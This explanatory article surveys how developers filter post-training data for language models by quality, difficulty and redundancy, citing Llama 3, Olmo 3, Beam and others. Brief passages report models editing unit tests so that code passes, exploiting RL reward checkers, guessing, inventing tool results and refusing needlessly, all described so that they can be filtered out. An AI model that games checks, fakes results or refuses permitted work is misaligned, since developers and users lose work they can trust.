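# Data curation for post-training of large language models: filtering by quality, difficulty and redundancy

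## Post-training data and what it means to curate it

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, until it can continue almost any passage plausibly. After this stage, called pre-training, the model has learned a great deal but answers questions unreliably, because a plausible continuation of one exam question is another exam question. Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards. Developers use it to make the model follow instructions, reason and behave as they intend. It uses far less text than pre-training, and its examples are prepared for the purpose. Data curation means deciding which of those examples the model trains on, in what form and how often.

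Post-training mostly uses three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given answers to given prompts. Preference training uses two answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model write its own answers and adjusts it according to the reward each one receives. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes a model trained with all three in that order.

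All of these methods change the probability π(y | x) that a model gives to each possible answer y to a prompt x. The model writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so π(y | x) is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens already written. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this in RL terms: the text so far is a state, the next token is an action, and the model is a policy, a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. Below, "policy" means the model being trained.

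### One prompt, three records

One problem in *math rlvr mini*, a public collection of maths problems, is to find the least positive integer that is divisible by 17 and whose digits sum to 17. The stored answer is 476.

To serve as an SFT example, the question needs a full written answer beside it. Here is one that would do. A number whose digits sum to 17 leaves remainder 8 on division by 9, and 17k does that only when k is 1, 10, 19, 28 and so on. The digits of 17, 170 and 323 each sum to 8, and those of the next candidate, 476, sum to 17. Training then minimises

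L_SFT = −log π(y | x)

averaged over the examples. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, this comes down to raising the probability of each token of the answer in turn. Nothing in the formula refers to truth. Had the written answer ended in 289 (which is 17 squared, with digits that sum to 19), the model would have learned to write 289 just as readily. For SFT, then, correctness is entirely the business of whoever picks the answers.

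A preference pair holds the same prompt with two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Say the chosen answer y_w is the solution above and the rejected answer y_l is the one ending in 289. Developers can use such pairs to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single score r(x, y). Its loss on one pair is

L_RM = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

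where σ is the logistic (sigmoid) function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Behind the formula stands the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of contests, in which the probability that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2 points and rises to 2.13 when it trails by 2.

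The next step is RL against those scores, with a brake. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where E is the average over prompts and over answers that the policy samples. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, normally the SFT model, and β sets the strength of the brake. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

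KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = E[ log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) ], with y sampled from π.

KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. Suppose the reference model solves the 17 problem one time in eight and the trained policy solves it one time in two. If we classify answers only as right or wrong, the divergence of the policy from the reference is 0.41 nats. The divergence of the reference from the policy is 0.32 nats, so the order of the two distributions matters. The KL penalty keeps the policy near the kinds of answers the reward model scores accurately, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Without it, training can raise the score while true quality stalls or falls, a failure known as over-optimisation.

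Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the best policy for the goal above has a known form: the reference probability times exp(r(x, y)/β), divided by a constant Z(x) that makes the probabilities sum to one. They solve that equation for r. The constant is hopeless to compute, because it sums over every possible answer, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

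L_DPO = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Each term is an implicit reward, equal to β times the log of how many times more probable the answer is under the policy than under the reference model. Training widens the gap between the two terms. Rafailov and colleagues also show that each pair's effect on the model is weighted by σ(implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w). This weight is close to 0 when the policy ranks the two answers in the labelled order by a wide margin, and close to 1 when it ranks them in the opposite order by a wide margin. With a margin of 2 points, the weight is 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second. This is sensible if the labels are right. But if a label is wrong and the policy ranks the answers correctly by 2 points, the mislabelled pair gets about seven times the weight of a correctly labelled pair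 that the policy ranks correctly by the same margin.

A model learns from the contrast between the two answers in a preference pair, so an answer that would be useless for SFT can still be useful in a pair. *Olmo 3* reports that further SFT on answers from Qwen 3 32B, a strong open model, made the Olmo model worse. But DPO improved it when answers from Qwen 3 32B were the chosen half of each pair and answers from the far smaller Qwen 3 0.6B were the rejected half. A quality score based on each answer alone could not have predicted both results.

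As an RL task, the record contains only the question and the final answer, 476, with no solution text to imitate. The policy writes several solutions, and a program called a verifier compares each final answer with the stored one and returns 1 or 0. In *Olmo 3*'s version of RL, each solution's credit is its reward minus the average reward of its group. If one solution in eight is right, the average is 0.125, so the right one gets +0.875 and each wrong one gets −0.125. Training then makes the tokens of the right solution more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. When all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every credit is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. The entry in *math rlvr mini* has the value 0.125 in a column headed "correct", which looks very much like a pass rate, the share of a model's sampled answers that were right. The column ranges from 0.13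 to 0.88, so the collection seems to leave out questions that the model always or never solved.

Not every RL task has a single numeric answer like 476. *Olmo 3*'s verifier runs test cases for code and small functions for instructions with checkable constraints. For open conversation, it uses a model judge, which is a language model prompted to grade the answer. In every case, the model writes its answers during training, so the curator can work only on the question, the answer key and the checker. An error in the key is especially harmful. If the key read 289 instead of 476, the solution with the slip would get full marks and a correct one would get none.

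### On-policy and off-policy data

An answer sampled from the current policy is on-policy data. Answers written by a person, another model or an older version of the same model are off-policy. Zhao and colleagues classify SFT and the usual form of DPO as off-policy, and RL as on-policy. Off-policy answers can show a model behaviour that it would rarely produce by itself. Training on on-policy answers corrects mistakes the model makes in the situations its own writing creates. This distinction is separate from the one between offline and online training, which depends on whether the dataset is fixed.

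DPO, as originally described, begins by sampling both answers from the reference model, but in practice most people download a preference dataset that other models wrote. For this case, Rafailov and colleagues advised running SFT on the chosen answers first, which moves the reference model closer to the source of the data. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) do this in *Human or Synthetic?*, using each preference record once as an SFT example and once as a pair. For its Tülu 3 models, the research institute Ai2 combined answers from its own SFT model with answers from several others. It used both new prompts and prompts from its SFT data, and had GPT-4o rate each answer from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The answer with the highest average became the chosen one, and a random pick from the lower-rated answers became the rejected one.

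### Why the data needs cleaning

Models now write most post-training data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the change from collections such as Natural Instructions, with 61 tasks and instructions written by people, to sets in which synthetic generation is central. The change is largely due to price. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human preference example costs about $1.30 to replicate, while a synthetic one costs one cent for helpfulness dialogues and two cents for summarisation. Synthetic text also carries the habits of the model that wrote it. The *Olmo 3* team had to filter out reasoning that broke off before the end, excessive repetition, and mentions of other developers, which a model trained on the data would copy. Human data can also be poor. Banerjee and colleagues found that one widely used human preference dataset did substantially worse than another, even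 after they restricted its domain and removed duplicates.

The labels are also unreliable. Two of the paper's authors independently judged the same 50 comparisons for each task. They agreed on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons and 60% of the summary comparisons, while chance would give about 50%. With only 50 comparisons per task, the margin of error is more than ten points either way, but the figures are in line with the 63% agreement Anthropic had reported for its much larger helpfulness dataset. Model annotators disagree too; in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), any two gave conflicting safety labels to between 10% and 20% of examples.

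Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, ran an independent reward model over five popular open preference datasets. In four of them, it scored the chosen answer higher only 70–80% of the time. The reward model also makes mistakes, so the remaining 20–30% is not a measure of labelling errors, though a second reward model gave similar results. Some disagreements between labellers are not errors either. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that labellers often disagree because their values differ, and that a preference dataset should preserve these differences. Dropping every contested pair gives cleaner labels but also removes the questions on which people disagree, so whether it improves the dataset depends on what the model is for.

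Open datasets also overlap because many reuse data from one another, and the same happens between stages of a single project. Of the 200,000 prompts in the preference set for *Olmo 3*'s reasoning model, about five in six come from sources also used for a sister model's SFT data. Combining several public collections therefore adds fewer new examples than the row count suggests, and it can multiply the influence of a widely copied source without anyone noticing. Reuse can also carry benchmark questions into training data and inflate test scores.

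### What a curator can do with an example

Curators can keep, drop, repair, repeat or reweight each training example. In *A Survey on Efficient Large Language Model Training*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) sort a large literature into similar categories and add the synthesis of new examples, which supplies much of the raw data.

Four of the five amount to choosing a weight w for each example's loss. Dropping the example sets w to 0, keeping it sets w to 1, showing it three times sets w to roughly 3, and reweighting allows anything in between. Repair changes the example itself. When a reasoning trace in one of its source datasets was cut off, *Olmo 3* generated a complete one with a higher length limit, and dropped the example only if the new attempt also failed to finish. Repair takes more work than deletion, but it keeps the prompt, and prompts whose answers get cut off are unlikely to be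 easy. A prompt can also be repeated with different answers. *Olmo 3* kept up to 16 for a single maths or code prompt, which gives the prompt more weight without training repeatedly on one wording of the solution.

### Two kinds of distribution shift

Any choice of weights other than a uniform one changes the mixture that the model learns from. If p(x, y) is the share of an example type in the raw pool, its share afterwards is w(x, y) · p(x, y), divided by the average weight. For example, if 20% of the prompts in a pool are hard, and a filter for correct answers passes 90% of the easy examples and 30% of the hard ones, hard prompts make up less than 8% of what remains, even if the curator did not intend to remove them. This distribution shift happens at a single point in time, without any change to the model, and the curator can see it by comparing the pool before and after filtering. The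 curator can restore the share of hard examples by giving the remaining ones more weight, and can recover some of the lost prompts by repairing their answers.

The other kind of shift happens even without filtering. Many developers train in rounds (Meta's Llama 3 went through six), and after each round the policy writes different answers while the stored data stays the same. The pair with 476 and 289 was useful when the policy often made that mistake. A round later, the policy may no longer make it, and no stored pair may cover the errors that remain. Answers that were on-policy when the developers collected them have become off-policy, and a reward model trained on them now has to score text unlike anything in its training set. KL divergence between the old and new policies is one measure of how far the policy has moved. Reweighting the old pairs helps much less here, because it can't add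 comparisons between answers that the old model almost never wrote. To get those comparisons, the developers have to sample from the new model and label again.

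## What developers have reported about their curation pipelines

Most published accounts of post-training list the developer's filters. Fewer give the number of examples each filter removed, and fewer still compare a model trained on the filtered data with one trained on the unfiltered data. Meta's Llama 3, from 2024, is old for this field but is still among the best documented models from a large company, and later developers use many of its curation steps.

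### Llama 3, round by round

Meta post-trained Llama 3 in six rounds. In each round, annotators chatted with the models and compared answers from two of them at every turn, and Meta trained a reward model on these comparisons. The best current model then generated between 10 and 30 new answers to each of the annotators' prompts, and the reward model was used to select one to keep, a procedure called rejection sampling. Meta combined these answers with synthetic examples for particular skills and a small amount of human-curated data to form the SFT set. It then trained models with SFT followed by DPO and used them to generate data for the next round.

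Each round of SFT started from the pre-trained model rather than the previous round's model, so improvements and any flaws carried over mainly through the data.

General English made up 53% of the SFT examples, reasoning and tool use 21%, code 15%, exam-style questions 8% and other languages 3%. Long documents made up 0.11% of the examples but about 5% of the tokens, because they averaged about 38,000 tokens each, 45 times the average of 846 for the whole set.

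Meta first cleaned the data with fixed rules. It then used a small Llama 3 model, fine-tuned as a classifier, to sort the examples into broad topics such as mathematical reasoning and narrow ones such as geometry and trigonometry. Next, it scored each example for quality and difficulty. Semantic deduplication, which removes examples with nearly the same meaning, came last because keeping the best of several near-duplicates requires scores. Meta used the topic labels and scores together to adjust the mix in every round, repeating some high-quality sources several times and sampling others less. It did not remove examples based on topic labels alone.

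Meta did not publish how many examples each step removed. Its clearest result for any filter came from a strict check on coding answers, which at first lowered benchmark scores, mainly because it removed too many hard prompts. Meta then revised the answers to some of the hardest prompts until they passed, which worked better than dropping those prompts.

### Cleaning by rule

The filters that take the least compute are rules that a program can apply to millions of examples without running a model. Meta wrote its rules after finding too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies in its early data. An apology is sometimes the right answer, so Meta searched for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and balanced their share of the data instead of deleting every example that contained one. For languages other than English, Meta also checked that the answer matched the prompt in language and script,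 so that a prompt in Hindi typed in Latin letters would not get an answer in Devanagari.

The Olmo 3 team removed examples with unclear or non-commercial licences, and reasoning that contained too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political positions. Much of the reasoning came from two Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The team also reduced the number of chats on some topics in a collection of real user chats, including bare greetings and requests for images, which a text model cannot fulfil. It judged this step by trying the resulting models on a set of prompts it had assembled by hand, so the evidence that it helped is informal.

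Training data for agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, needs more rules because each record has more parts that can be malformed. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon post-trained GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a public base model. The team's programs checked that the markers around each stretch of reasoning came in pairs, that the user, assistant and tool turns followed a valid order, and that no example exceeded 120,000 tokens. They repaired faulty system prompts, malformed reasoning markers and unfinished final turns, and dropped records that had no assistant answer to learn from.

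The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, lists similar checks for traces, the records of everything a model did on a task. Every assistant turn had to contain reasoning, and every tool call had to name a known tool, pass valid arguments and get exactly one reply. In its chat data, Reflection kept at most three copies of the same prompt in each cluster of similar conversations. It also cut each conversation off at the first answer that repeated an earlier one word for word.

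Rules like these catch only the faults that a developer has already noticed and can describe to a program. They can miss an unjustified refusal, for example, because it can be well formed. *ZGCM-1* (2026), on an open model for maths and agentic search, describes a separate filter meant to remove refusals that are needless or caused by a quirk of the environment in which the answer was generated, while keeping those that matter for safety.

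### How much each step removes

Published figures for how much data is removed vary widely. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) reports some of the largest cuts. It describes two RL sets, one for ordinary instructions and one for reasoning, drawn from the same pool of 200,000 candidate prompts.

| Data and step | Before | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues: SFT examples, overlap with benchmarks | 9,019,116 | 9,014,929 | 0.05% |
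| Olmo 3: SFT examples, extra clean-up before training the 32B model | 2,268,468 | 2,253,916 | 0.6% |
| Chang and colleagues: prompts for the final, preference-based RL stage | 112,052 | 75,815 | 32% |
| *NebulaExp-8B*: RL prompts for instructions | 200,000 | 53,000 | 74% |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*: all RL tasks | several million | nearly 1 million | most |
| Chang and colleagues: general tool-use tasks for RL | 10,000 | about 2,000 | 80% |
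| Chang and colleagues: web-search questions for RL | 36,614 | about 2,200 | 94% |
| *NebulaExp-8B*: RL prompts for reasoning | 200,000 | 8,000 | 96% |

The two SFT steps removed less than 1% of their data, while most of the RL pipelines discarded the majority of theirs, partly because the SFT data had already been cleaned. Chang and colleagues took all of their data from 17 public datasets and used the records as released. The Olmo 3 team had checked its code answers against tests before this late clean-up, which targeted only irrelevant prompts and answers that gave the model a wrong identity. The clean-up removed 8% of the prompts from one collection of user chats and almost nothing from the maths and code sources.

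RL prompts also take more compute than SFT examples. An SFT example needs one pass through the model each time it is used in training. An RL prompt needs a whole group of fresh answers (16 per prompt in Amazon's reasoning stage and 64 at first in its coding stage), which are wasted if they all earn the same reward. A single answer to one of the web-search questions can involve 100 tool calls, so Chang and colleagues filtered those questions in two steps. They first removed the questions that the model could answer at least once in eight tries with its tools switched off, about a quarter of the set. They then let the model try each remaining question eight times with the tools on, and it never solved 15.5% of them and always solved 31.4%. They kept only the questions it solved one, two or three times.

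These figures imply that the model solved roughly 45% of the remaining questions between four and seven times. Those questions would still have given mixed rewards, and so a training signal. The developers dropped them to spend limited compute on harder questions, and could reasonably have kept them if generating answers had taken less compute.

SFT data is sometimes cut more heavily. *ZGCM-1* reports that removing about half of the raw SFT candidates gave a better model than keeping them all. A small cut is therefore weak evidence of how clean a dataset is unless one also knows how it was processed beforehand.

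The number of examples of each kind can also be a poor measure of their share of the training. In Amazon's SFT set, maths and coding-agent records make up 18.8% of the examples but 49.1% of the tokens that the model learns to write, while general tool-use records make up 39.6% of the examples but only 14.2% of those tokens. Removing 5% of the examples could therefore change the training very little or a great deal, depending on which examples the filter removed.

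Developers also differ on how much the SFT and RL data should overlap. The pipeline in *NebulaExp-8B* removes exact and near-duplicates across the two so that the model does not overfit to repeated patterns. *AgentOmnia* (2026) instead describes an RL set of 5,000 agent tasks that deliberately overlaps with the SFT data by 10–20%, to stop the policy from drifting too far during RL. Both reasons are plausible, and the better choice probably depends on how long the RL stage runs and what else limits drift.

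### Checking the tasks themselves

Reflection gathered several million RL tasks from open repositories, commercial vendors and its own generators. Its report on Beam defines a high-quality task as one with "zero noise" in its reward. A task does not meet this definition if its instructions are incomplete, or if a correct answer can go unrewarded or a wrong one can be rewarded.

The software-engineering tasks went through the longest series of checks:

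1. The tests had to fail on the original code and pass once the reference fix was in place.
2. Model judges read the problem statement, the reference fix and the tests, looking for leaked solutions, missing information and tests that did not match the request. Reflection rewrote descriptions that it could repair.
3. A stricter review asked whether a solver could work out every tested requirement, whether the tests enforced the requested behaviour, and whether a trivial or incomplete solution could pass. The judge did not see the reference fix. Each of the three questions went to the judge three times, and a single negative verdict was enough to reject the task.
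4. Two agents then worked on the code itself. One looked for reasonable solutions that the tests would wrongly reject. The other tried to write bad solutions that the tests would accept.
5. Reflection balanced the surviving tasks across programming languages and repositories, limited variants of the same change, and removed tasks that a reference model solved reliably.

The third step is severe. If the judge wrongly rejected a good task in 5% of calls, nine independent calls would discard 37% of the good tasks. The real loss is probably smaller because verdicts on the same task will tend to agree, but a developer needs a very large pool to use this kind of rule.

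For terminal tasks, in which the model works through a command line, Reflection required a script with the reference solution to earn full reward in all five runs and a script that did nothing to earn zero in all five. It then gave an agent a list of known tricks, told it to get the reward without doing the work, and removed any task where the agent succeeded.

Reflection started with over a million maths and science questions. It dropped those on which a strong model did worse than a weak one, because that often means the answer key is wrong. It also dropped questions with guessable answers, including yes/no questions and those with answers that were unusually common across the pool, such as 0, 1 or π. A model rewarded for lucky guesses may learn to guess instead of working the problem out. Reflection also excluded requests for proofs, questions with several separate answers and anything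 not in English, mostly because the checkers could not grade them reliably or the format did not fit. The final pool was 65% maths, 17% physics, 11% chemistry and 4% biology, with the rest from other sciences.

Office tasks, such as writing a report or building a spreadsheet, have no unit test. Reflection had an agent write these tasks and a judge from the same model family approve them. Models from a different family then voted on the approved tasks, and only about 42% passed. This suggests that a judge misses many faults in tasks written by a model from its own family, though the second family may have rejected some tasks by mistake.

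Beam's SFT stage was short by comparison, because Reflection used it mainly to teach formats and to seed good reasoning. When Reflection made tool-use examples from its own RL tasks, it kept only traces that earned full reward, passed its graders and fitted into 64,000 tokens, with at most three per task. Without the per-task limit, easy tasks would take up much of the set, because they yield far more successful traces than hard ones. Reflection also used open-source traces, to which this rule did not apply.

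Reflection kept checking tasks during training and removed those the model found new ways to exploit, so the pool shrank over time. A task can pass every inspection and still have a flaw that shows up once training strongly rewards a capable model for exploiting it.

### Testing whether the data helps

The Olmo 3 team tested its SFT sources one at a time. It trained one model on a base mix of 100,000 examples from a large open reasoning dataset, and others on the base mix plus up to 100,000 examples from one other source. The base mix alone averaged 39.2 across nine benchmarks. Adding SYNTHETIC-2, a set of problems with verified answers, raised the average to 47.3. Adding prompts with checkable constraints instead raised it to 45.9. With those prompts, the score on a test of instruction following rose from 35.7 to 70.4, but one of the two coding scores fell from 35.4 to 25.0.

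For code, the team replaced the base mix's examples instead of adding to them. Both replacements it tried lowered the average score. With code data from NVIDIA's Nemotron collection, eight of the nine scores fell, including both coding scores, and only a science test improved, by two points. The final SFT set still includes 113,777 Nemotron code examples because the team reasoned that nearly every source helped on at least one benchmark, so the mix should contain some of each.

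That standard is easy to meet. Even if a source had no effect, random variation would put it ahead of the base mix on at least one of nine benchmarks more than 99% of the time. The comparisons are also confounded, because a model trained on the base mix plus another source saw up to twice as many examples as the base model. Gains of ten points or more on a single skill are too large to be noise, so the test does show what each source is good for, but it gives a much weaker reason to keep a source whose only benefit is a point or two.

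*ZGCM-1* comes closer to a direct test of filtering. Its developers graded SFT candidates on qualities such as educational value and logical soundness, using a model calibrated against human labels. They then compared training runs with different amounts of filtering. Removing about half of the candidates gave a higher average benchmark score than using all of them, but scores on some individual benchmarks fell.

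Amazon applied a much simpler filter in its final RL stage, which uses a public reward model to improve open-ended answers. Chang and colleagues considered three public preference datasets as sources of prompts. Removing records with missing, empty or otherwise degenerate answers shrank the datasets by 23% to 37%. When the team trained on the unfiltered prompts of one dataset, HH-RLHF, the model got noticeably worse at coding and at following instructions. In the final run, on the filtered prompts, the benchmarks the team monitored moved by at most 1.3 points. If the filter made the difference, the broken answers must have been a sign of bad prompts, because the policy sees only the prompts in this stage and not the stored answers.

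The same team ran SFT for three passes over the 9 million examples, but scores on held-out benchmarks levelled off during the first pass, so a smaller set might have done as well. Confirming that would require a separate run on less data, and SFT had already taken about 13 days on 512 GPUs, more GPU time than any other stage the team could account for.

Upstage, the South Korean developer of Solar Open, concentrated on difficulty. It collected about 140,000 answers from five model configurations, on the theory that strong models agree on easy questions and diverge on hard ones. A language model then compared pairs of questions and labelled the harder one in each, and Upstage trained a classifier on these labels. Upstage used the classifier to help filter the SFT data, keep elementary questions from dominating, and select hard examples for stricter checks, some of them manual. It later used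 the classifier to help choose RL prompts.

Upstage also used the classifier to improve its question generator. At first the generator wrote mostly trivial questions, so Upstage repeatedly scored its output and retrained it to write harder ones. However, models also disagree about ambiguous or badly worded questions, so a classifier built on disagreement can mistake these for hard ones. The method therefore needs the stricter checks on hard examples.

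### What closed developers leave out

Nearly all of this detail comes from developers who release their models' weights or publish their recipes for others to reproduce. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose far less. The system cards and model cards for their 2025 models list broad kinds of training data, such as public web text, licensed material and data from users or paid workers, and mention that the company filters it. They do not give the size of the SFT or preference sets, the order of the filters or the share of data each one removes. The companies' research posts can be much more specific about a single experiment, but a method that worked in an experiment may not be part of the pipeline behind a released model.

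Reports from open developers have gaps too. Chang and colleagues complain that in most post-training reports "the details a team would actually need are the least disclosed", and they acknowledge that some of their conclusions rest on experience rather than full ablations (comparison runs in which only one step changes). Such runs are expensive for a large model, and a developer with a deadline has little reason to do them once a filter seems to work.

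## Filtering instruction data by quality

A quality filter scores each SFT example and keeps those that score well. Ideally, the score would reflect whether the trained model is better with the example than without it, but testing this directly would take a training run for every example. Filters instead use a substitute, such as a reward model's score, a model judge's grade, the result of running code or checking an answer, the model's training loss, or an estimate of how much the example helps with a chosen task.

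### The small datasets of 2023

Heavy filtering became popular in 2023. While preparing the SFT data for Llama 2, Meta found that many public collections lacked variety and quality, especially for dialogue. It set aside millions of third-party examples, used a much smaller number from its own vendors, and reported notably better results. It stopped collecting annotations at 27,540. In a check of 180 examples, the SFT model's answers often seemed as good as the handwritten ones, so Meta shifted its annotators' effort towards comparing answers.

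In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an academic collection. On 300 test prompts, people rated the model's answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The raters also tended to prefer its answers to those of a same-sized model trained on Alpaca, which contains 52,000 instructions with answers from an older OpenAI model. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pre-training, and that supervised fine-tuning mostly teaches it a format for its answers.

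That may hold for chat, but it's a poor guide to reasoning. Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCodeReasoning*, fine-tuned models on solutions to programming problems and found that scores were still rising when the training set reached 736,712 examples.

*LIMA* also tests filtering directly. Smaller models trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers scored half a point higher, on a six-point scale, than models trained on 2,000 unfiltered ones. However, the filter removed every answer shorter than 1,200 characters, and ChatGPT graded the models' responses, so some of the gain could be a reward for length.

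### Reward models and model judges

For Llama 3, Meta classified examples as high quality if their reward model scores were in the top quarter. Such a cut-off passes a quarter of the pool however good or bad the pool is.

Training a reward model also doesn't ensure that its scores are comparable across prompts. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding five points to every answer to one prompt wouldn't change it. A filter that ranks the whole pool needs scores that are comparable across prompts. Rejection sampling doesn't, because it only ranks answers to the same prompt.

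Meta also used Llama 3 to grade general English examples on a three-point scale for accuracy, instruction following and tone, and coding examples on a two-point scale for bugs and for meeting the user's intention. Only examples with full marks counted as high quality.

In *AlpaGasus*, the best-known test of using a language model judge to filter data, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT grade the accuracy of all 52,002 Alpaca examples from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. Three people compared a 13-billion-parameter model trained on this subset with one trained on all the examples. The model trained on the subset won on 63 of the 160 prompts, tied on 64 and lost on 33.

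The model trained on the filtered set did worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, than the model trained on the full set. The smaller, 7-billion-parameter version scored 38.8 with the filtered set and 40.9 with the full one. A random set of the same size as the filtered one gave 36.9, so filtering with the judge was better than random selection but didn't make up for the missing data. The filter also removed 88% of the coding examples, compared with 82% of all examples, and the filtered model was no better at writing code.

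The grades were also coarse. ChatGPT graded in half-point steps, and when Chen and colleagues lowered the threshold from 4.5 to 4.0, the set grew from 9,000 to 39,000 examples. About 30,000 examples, more than half of the dataset, therefore had the same grade of 4.0, so the grades could not distinguish between them.

Reward models and judges can both reward an answer's surface features rather than its quality. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined five features (length, structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy) and found that preference models favoured them and were poorly calibrated to human preferences. Further training on synthetic contrasting examples reduced the problem with little loss of the reward models' general ability. The tests covered only single-turn prompts in English.

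The size of the length bias depends heavily on the judge and the test. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. On a scale where zero means no bias and positive values favour the longer answer, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.40. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter answer at −0.12. When the shorter answer was a truncated version of the other, all five judges in the study picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time. The study found no uniform tendency for judges to favour their own model family.

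*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a length bias of at most 0.010 in each of 21 judges on MT-Bench, a standard set of conversation prompts. The two studies use different pairs and probably different scales, so their figures can't be compared directly. A judge that shows little length bias on ordinary answers may still score padded ones too highly. A developer can check for this by padding a few hundred examples and grading them again. Both studies had judges compare two answers, while a data filter usually grades one at a time.

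Judges differ much more in accuracy. On JudgeBench, a set of hard comparisons, *Reliability without Validity* reports chance-corrected agreement (0 is guessing, 1 is perfect) of 0.31 for GPT-4o, 0.61 for GPT-5.4 and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. For difficult data, the choice of judge probably matters more than any correction for length.

### Requiring one signal or both

For Llama 3, Meta kept an example if the reward model put it in the top quarter or if the judge gave it the maximum score. The two signals often disagreed, and Meta reported that combining them gave the best recall (the share of good examples that a filter keeps) on an internal test set.

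Suppose a pool has 1,000 examples, 400 of them good. The reward model selects 250 and the judge selects 300, and 70% of each selection is good. The two selections share only 100 examples, of which 90 are good.

| Rule | Kept | Good | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 250 | 175 | 70% | 44% |
| Judge alone | 300 | 210 | 70% | 53% |
| Either one | 450 | 295 | 66% | 74% |
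| Both | 100 | 90 | 90% | 23% |

An "or" rule keeps every example that either signal would keep, so with the same thresholds its recall is at least as high as that of either signal alone. Meta's result therefore follows almost entirely from how the rule is defined. Meta did not publish the rule's precision, so it is unclear how many bad examples the rule also kept. Meta also published no comparison of models trained with and without the rule.

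An "and" rule, which keeps only examples that both signals rate as good, can never raise recall, but it raises precision when the two signals make different mistakes. If both signals give long answers high scores, the 100 examples kept might include 30 long, bad ones. Precision would then stay at 70%, and recall would drop below 20%.

Which rule is better depends on whether keeping a bad example does more harm than discarding a good one. In general chat data, a mediocre answer does little damage, and Meta could still thin the set afterwards by removing duplicates and adjusting the mix. A bad example can do more harm in training data for agents. *TACO* (2026), on models that write code to manipulate images, describes three filters applied in sequence, all of which a trace had to pass. The developers first reran all the code and dropped traces whose recorded results didn't match the real ones,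 because such traces would teach the model to invent results. They then dropped tasks that a small model could solve without tools within eight tries. Finally, they had Gemini 3 Pro remove traces with incoherent reasoning or pointless tool use.

### Running the code and checking the answer

The verifiers used to reward answers in RL can also filter SFT data by keeping only the answers that pass the tests or match the key. These checks aren't affected by length or style, but their accuracy depends on the quality of the tests or the key. Checking the final answer also doesn't evaluate the reasoning, so a solution that reaches the correct answer through two errors that cancel out would pass.

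Meta checked Llama 3's synthetic coding data by running the code, because training the largest model on its own coding answers didn't help and sometimes made it worse. Meta generated about a million coding dialogues, ran each solution through a parser, a style checker and unit tests written by the model, and sent failures back to the model for revision. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and then corrected. When a solution failed a test, the model could change the test instead of the code, so passing is weaker evidence that the code is correct than passing tests the model can't edit.

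Filtering code for correctness can make a dataset worse. Ahmad and colleagues took 445,618 solutions that DeepSeek R1 had written to competition problems and trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on three versions of the set. The model scored 54.1 on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, when trained on all the solutions, 47.0 when trained on only the 151,251 that passed the tests, and 52.3 when trained on an equal number that failed.

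Ahmad and colleagues explain the result by noting that the failing solutions came from harder problems. The experiment therefore compares hard problems with easy ones as much as it compares incorrect code with correct code. On their other benchmark, CodeContests, the two sets gave almost the same score, 15.3 for the correct solutions and 15.5 for the incorrect ones. A fairer test of correctness would use correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems.

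Filtering for correctness did help in a different setting. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) describes a method for fine-tuning a model on generated solutions to solve more problems when given several tries. Removing the solutions that failed their tests raised single-try accuracy on all three code benchmarks but hardly changed the share of problems solved within many tries.

*Seed-Coder* (2025) reports that its correctness judge removed many hard examples, as Meta's judge had. Its developers recovered some of them by having a model write solutions and tests, run them, and revise the failed solutions until they passed or reached the limit on attempts.

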